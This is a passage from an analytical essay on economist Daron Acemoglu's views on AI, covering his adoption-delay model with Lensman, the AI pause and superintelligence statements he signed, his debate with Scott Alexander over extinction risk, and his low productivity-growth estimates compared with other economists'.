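None of these models includes a decision about training. Acemoglu and Lensman cite the pause letter in their first paragraph, as a call to slow or pause "the development and adoption" of AI, but their planner controls only adoption. The technology keeps improving at the rate gₙ even when nobody uses it. A planner who controls adoption would gain nothing from a training pause, because better technology does no harm in their model until someone uses it. The model therefore excludes the possibility that a system is dangerous before its release.

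A training pause could still help if firms were adopting AI too soon and the government had no tax or sandbox to stop them, because the technology they misused would be less powerful. But it would be a crude substitute for controls on use, and six months is very short in the model. In the main example, six months without a disaster lower the estimated probability of one from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. The Future of Life Institute hoped to use the time to write safety protocols, which might make AI less dangerous, but Acemoglu and Lensman leave such work out of their model. They note that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may become the better choice.

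The paper supports part of Acemoglu's reason for signing, which was that a six-month delay would have little downside. In the model, a short delay in adoption has little downside, especially when the technology is growing fast.

Gans's objection doesn't quite apply to the letter either. He quotes its request to pause training, then calls it "a pause on AI adoption". *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, concludes that "the case for a pause is a case for learning" while it lasts. But under the letter's proposal, people would have kept using GPT-4, and any harms that appear only through use would have kept appearing. People could not have learned in the same way about the more powerful models that the letter was meant to delay.

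## Where he parted from existential-risk advocates and optimistic economists

Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out systems that are dangerous before anyone releases them, the case existential-risk advocates worry about most. Less than two years before signing the pause letter, Acemoglu had told newspaper readers not to worry about such systems.

### Superintelligence

In *The AI we should fear is already here*, published in the Washington Post in July 2021, Acemoglu named several famous people who had warned about superintelligence, including Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell. He thought they were worried about the wrong dangers. He argued that AI was already replacing workers, helping China watch the Uyghurs, influencing bail decisions in American courts and distorting debate on social media. He cited research he had done with three colleagues, which found that firms that increase their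 use of AI by 1 percent cut hiring by about 1 percent. He ended by asking readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that harm today is no evidence against greater harm later. Climate change already causes wildfires, he argued, but that is no reason to ignore the risk of famine in 2100. Alexander also looked up the hiring paper and found that it reported no discernible effect on jobs or wages across whole occupations or industries. He thought the two dangers were different in kind, because people have always misused new technology, including electricity, but a superintelligent system would be a new sort of actor whose goals its makers only partly control.

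Alexander is right about the logic, but he goes slightly too far in writing that the article contains no other argument. Acemoglu also claimed that AI did nothing close to true reasoning and that recent progress had little to do with AGI. If true, these claims would be a reason to worry less about superintelligence arriving soon. But Acemoglu gave them only a few sentences, and they look much weaker now. In 2021 he thought AI was poor at understanding language, but by 2026 he was praising its mathematical proofs.

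He still dismissed the risk of human extinction in 2023. When asked whether it was a serious issue in *The releasing of ChatGPT will be remembered as one of the most...*, a Bocconi University interview about *Power and Progress*, he answered "No" and said that talk of killer robots distracts from more urgent and "admittedly mundane" problems. His biggest worry was that companies would use AI in ways that weaken workers and increase inequality. His second was that AI would centralize control of information and so damage democracy.

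The headline uses the phrase "irresponsible acts of the 21st century". Acemoglu was more careful, saying that in ten years we *may* see OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 that way. He gave the example of education, where students might stop learning to write and teachers might spend all their time trying to keep up.

Signing the letter doesn't contradict these views, because his reasons had nothing to do with extinction and two of the letter's four questions were about his own subjects. But if talk of extinction distracts people from what happens to workers, the letter's question about whether nonhuman minds might replace us was likely to add to the distraction, and his signature helped publicize the letter. The letter also didn't address his complaint about OpenAI, which was about releasing finished models.

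He made a much better argument in *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), a column that the Oman Observer carried. Suppose somebody invents AGI in 2040. In 2039, AI is already extremely capable and people still control it, perhaps through a single company. That company could use it to destroy democracy, either deliberately or by accident, for example by enriching its shareholders until inequality became too great for democracy to work. Aligning the AI wouldn't help, because the AI would be doing what the company wanted. Acemoglu concluded that we need stronger institutions to restrain technology companies and to hold governments that control AI accountable.

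This is a good argument that alignment isn't enough, but it doesn't show that alignment is unnecessary. Acemoglu acknowledged the objection that alignment would really matter once AGI existed, but answered that human misuse is the more immediate danger. A later danger can still be the larger one, so his answer depends largely on his passing remark that AGI seems "highly unlikely".

In another column, which MIT News quotes, he called AI one of the gravest threats humanity has ever faced. He added that the risk is "not only (or even mainly)" that superintelligent machines will rule over us. He was more concerned that people would lose the ability to learn and think for themselves.

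### Other open statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first 50 names on the list include Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who expects AI to raise productivity much more than Acemoglu does, but not Acemoglu himself. Hundreds of people signed, so Acemoglu may appear further down the list, but not signing would fit what he was saying that year.

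He did sign the Future of Life Institute's next big statement, released on 22 October 2025. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists him among the Nobel laureates who signed. The signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work could proceed safely and controllably.

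The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* goes much further than the pause letter because it has no end date, but signing it doesn't commit anyone to believing in extinction. Its preamble lists concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to "potential human extinction". Hardin quotes several signatories on their reasons, but not Acemoglu. My best guess is that his reason was economic, since he has objected for years to AGI as a goal.

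According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that nobody had explained how such a moratorium would work. Scott Alexander, who had criticized Acemoglu in 2021, was among those who defended the statement, arguing that agreement in principle motivates people to work out the details. The advocacy group Encode AI also lists Acemoglu as a supporter of its AI 2030 statement, along with Russell and Max Tegmark.

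### How much growth?

Acemoglu's other opponents expect AI to make nearly everyone richer. In their December 2023 essay, Acemoglu and Johnson disputed a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years and raise world output by 7 percent. That extra growth would leave productivity about 16 percent higher. Some industry insiders went further and saw a 10 percent chance that world output would start growing by more than 30 percent a year. Acemoglu and Johnson wrote that the gains would be smaller than enthusiasts claimed, but gave no figure of their own.

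Acemoglu produced a figure in 2024, in a paper that appeared in a journal the following year as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If tasks that make up 10 percent of the economy's costs become 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 2 percent more with the same workers and machines. Acemoglu expects firms to automate only about 5 percent of tasks profitably within ten years, which would raise productivity by a total of about 0.55 percent. These figures imply an average saving of about 11 percent on those tasks. He puts the rise in GDP at 1 to 1.5 percent. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that he was still giving these numbers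 in June 2026.

Goldman Sachs forecast output per worker, which also rises when firms buy more equipment, while Acemoglu's 0.55 percent excludes that effect. But this difference can't explain most of the gap. For Acemoglu's formula to produce a 16 percent gain, AI would have to take on half of all tasks and make them 32 percent cheaper.

Acemoglu expects small savings because most studies of AI's benefits looked at easy, well-defined tasks, and he thinks AI will help less with hard ones that depend on context. The estimate's omissions are harder to defend. Noah Smith complained on Noahpinion that Acemoglu had arbitrarily assumed away parts of his own model. The formula covers cheaper ways of doing existing work but not new products or discoveries, though Acemoglu agrees that AI will contribute through these too. If many of them arrive within the decade, his estimate of 0.55 percent is too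 low.

Tyler Cowen pressed him on this in July 2026, in the Conversations with Tyler podcast episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*. Cowen said he would be shocked if AI did less than the computer boom of the late 1990s, which raised productivity growth by at least half a percentage point a year. Over ten years that comes to about 5 percent, nine times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu replied that the boom followed two decades of investment, and that growth over the whole period was not especially fast. He expects AI to bring one or two very good years in the same way. He said he would now raise his estimate "a little bit, but not radically", because the models had improved faster than he expected but the applications built on them had come more slowly.

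Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034, so nobody can yet settle his disagreement with the optimistic economists. The slow spread of AI applications fits his view, but any technology that takes years to install would also spread slowly, so it isn't strong evidence against the optimists.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson helps run a dashboard that tracks 4.6 million American workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *We are driving in the fog* that it shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4 percent a year, while the overall labor market looks calm. But Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that five common measures of exposure differ most on the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. Smith pointed to a study in which firms that adopt AI hire more than others in their industry,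 though those firms may be taking business from their rivals.

### Small gains and large harm

Acemoglu could expect little from AI and still fear it greatly because of so-so automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. In the 2021 article, he called this a "double whammy for labor".

His later estimate shows how lopsided this can be. In an economy with an output of 100, if wages were the whole cost of the automated tasks, workers would lose 5 in pay, firms would spend 4.45 on software instead, and the economy would gain 0.55. For every dollar of gain, about nine dollars of wages would disappear from those tasks, and the people who earned them would have to find other work. GDP also doesn't measure much of what Acemoglu fears, because software bought to monitor staff or manipulate users counts as output like any other purchase.

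The same estimate also limits the harm to workers. If firms automate only 5 percent of tasks in ten years, most people will keep doing most of what they do now. For the damage to be large, it would have to fall heavily on a few groups, as it did on the handloom weavers. Acemoglu's fears about surveillance and the control of information don't depend on the estimate.

Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that very large gains from automation would need something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. If it came, and 30 or 40 percent of new graduates couldn't find jobs, he would fear for democracy, because "wherever that has happened in the past, you've had revolutions".

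Acemoglu's disagreements with Goldman Sachs and with people who fear extinction therefore both depend on his prediction that AGI is not close. If that prediction is wrong, his growth forecast is far too low, and he loses his main reason for setting superintelligence aside.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Brynjolfsson and fellow economists Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a short statement on AI and the economy. More than 200 people had signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatories, including Cowen and Paul Krugman.

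The signatories agreed that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, causing large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. They wanted economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it towards complementing people, but they named no policies.

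Two days after the release, Acemoglu told Cowen that he would raise his own forecast only slightly. He could still sign the statement because it is about what AI may do. In his account, which Smith quotes, the organizers approached him, he didn't feel able to sign their first version, and he helped revise it. He said he wholeheartedly agreed with the ending, which is about steering AI. Smith guesses that Acemoglu had added this part, which is plausible, but Acemoglu didn't say so. By contrast, other people wrote the pause letter he had signed.

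He wanted redirection because he thought the pursuit of AGI amounts to "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", as quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. He and Johnson had similarly argued in 2023 that trying to match human abilities across the board encourages automation. Matching those abilities doesn't have to lead to automation, since a system that can do everything a nurse does could still be used to advise nurses. But a hospital paying for both would need a reason to keep the nurses, and a laboratory that measures its progress by how many human tasks its model can do isn't trying to find one.

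John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought the statement was absurd. He said it called for policymakers to act now, "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and said that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His argument resembles Smith's objection that nobody can predict which inventions will help workers.

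Acemoglu has a partial answer to Cochrane. He told Cowen that he had never wanted a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker and ban the rest. He said change has to start with what entrepreneurs and companies aspire to build, with public policy in "a supporting role". That is very different from the position Cochrane was attacking. But nine months earlier Acemoglu had signed the superintelligence statement, which calls for a ban on a technology before anyone has built it. To defend that, he would need an argument like the one for delay in his paper with Lensman, that waiting does little harm compared with damage nobody can undo.

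### What he grants and what he rejects

By August 2026 Acemoglu had no patience with people who deny that AI can do anything. Some of them, often on the left, call language models "stochastic parrots" that only string together plausible words. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*..., he said you would need to have your head in the sand to believe that now. He granted that the best models were making real advances in comprehension, coding, science and mathematics, and thought it was "really great, the way proofs are being done".

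He was just as impatient with people who are sure that AI will be good for everybody. He said the models still needed "a lot of detailed babysitting", and he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. He noted that employment in customer service had barely changed.

On policy he had moved closer to people in both camps. He was pleased that Brynjolfsson, with whom he still disagreed about productivity, now also wanted to redirect AI. In June he had called for global safety rules and cooperation with China and said, as existential-risk advocates had for years, that the AI race must not get out of control.

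Acemoglu had also become less certain about who will control AI. Cowen argued that cheap open models, many of them Chinese, make it very hard for any company to dominate. Acemoglu gave about a 30 percent chance that the profits will go to chipmakers or firms that build applications rather than to the companies that make the models, though he admitted he was making the number up. Cowen asked why it wasn't 95 percent. Acemoglu answered that investors were valuing OpenAI and Anthropic as though the winner would take nearly everything.
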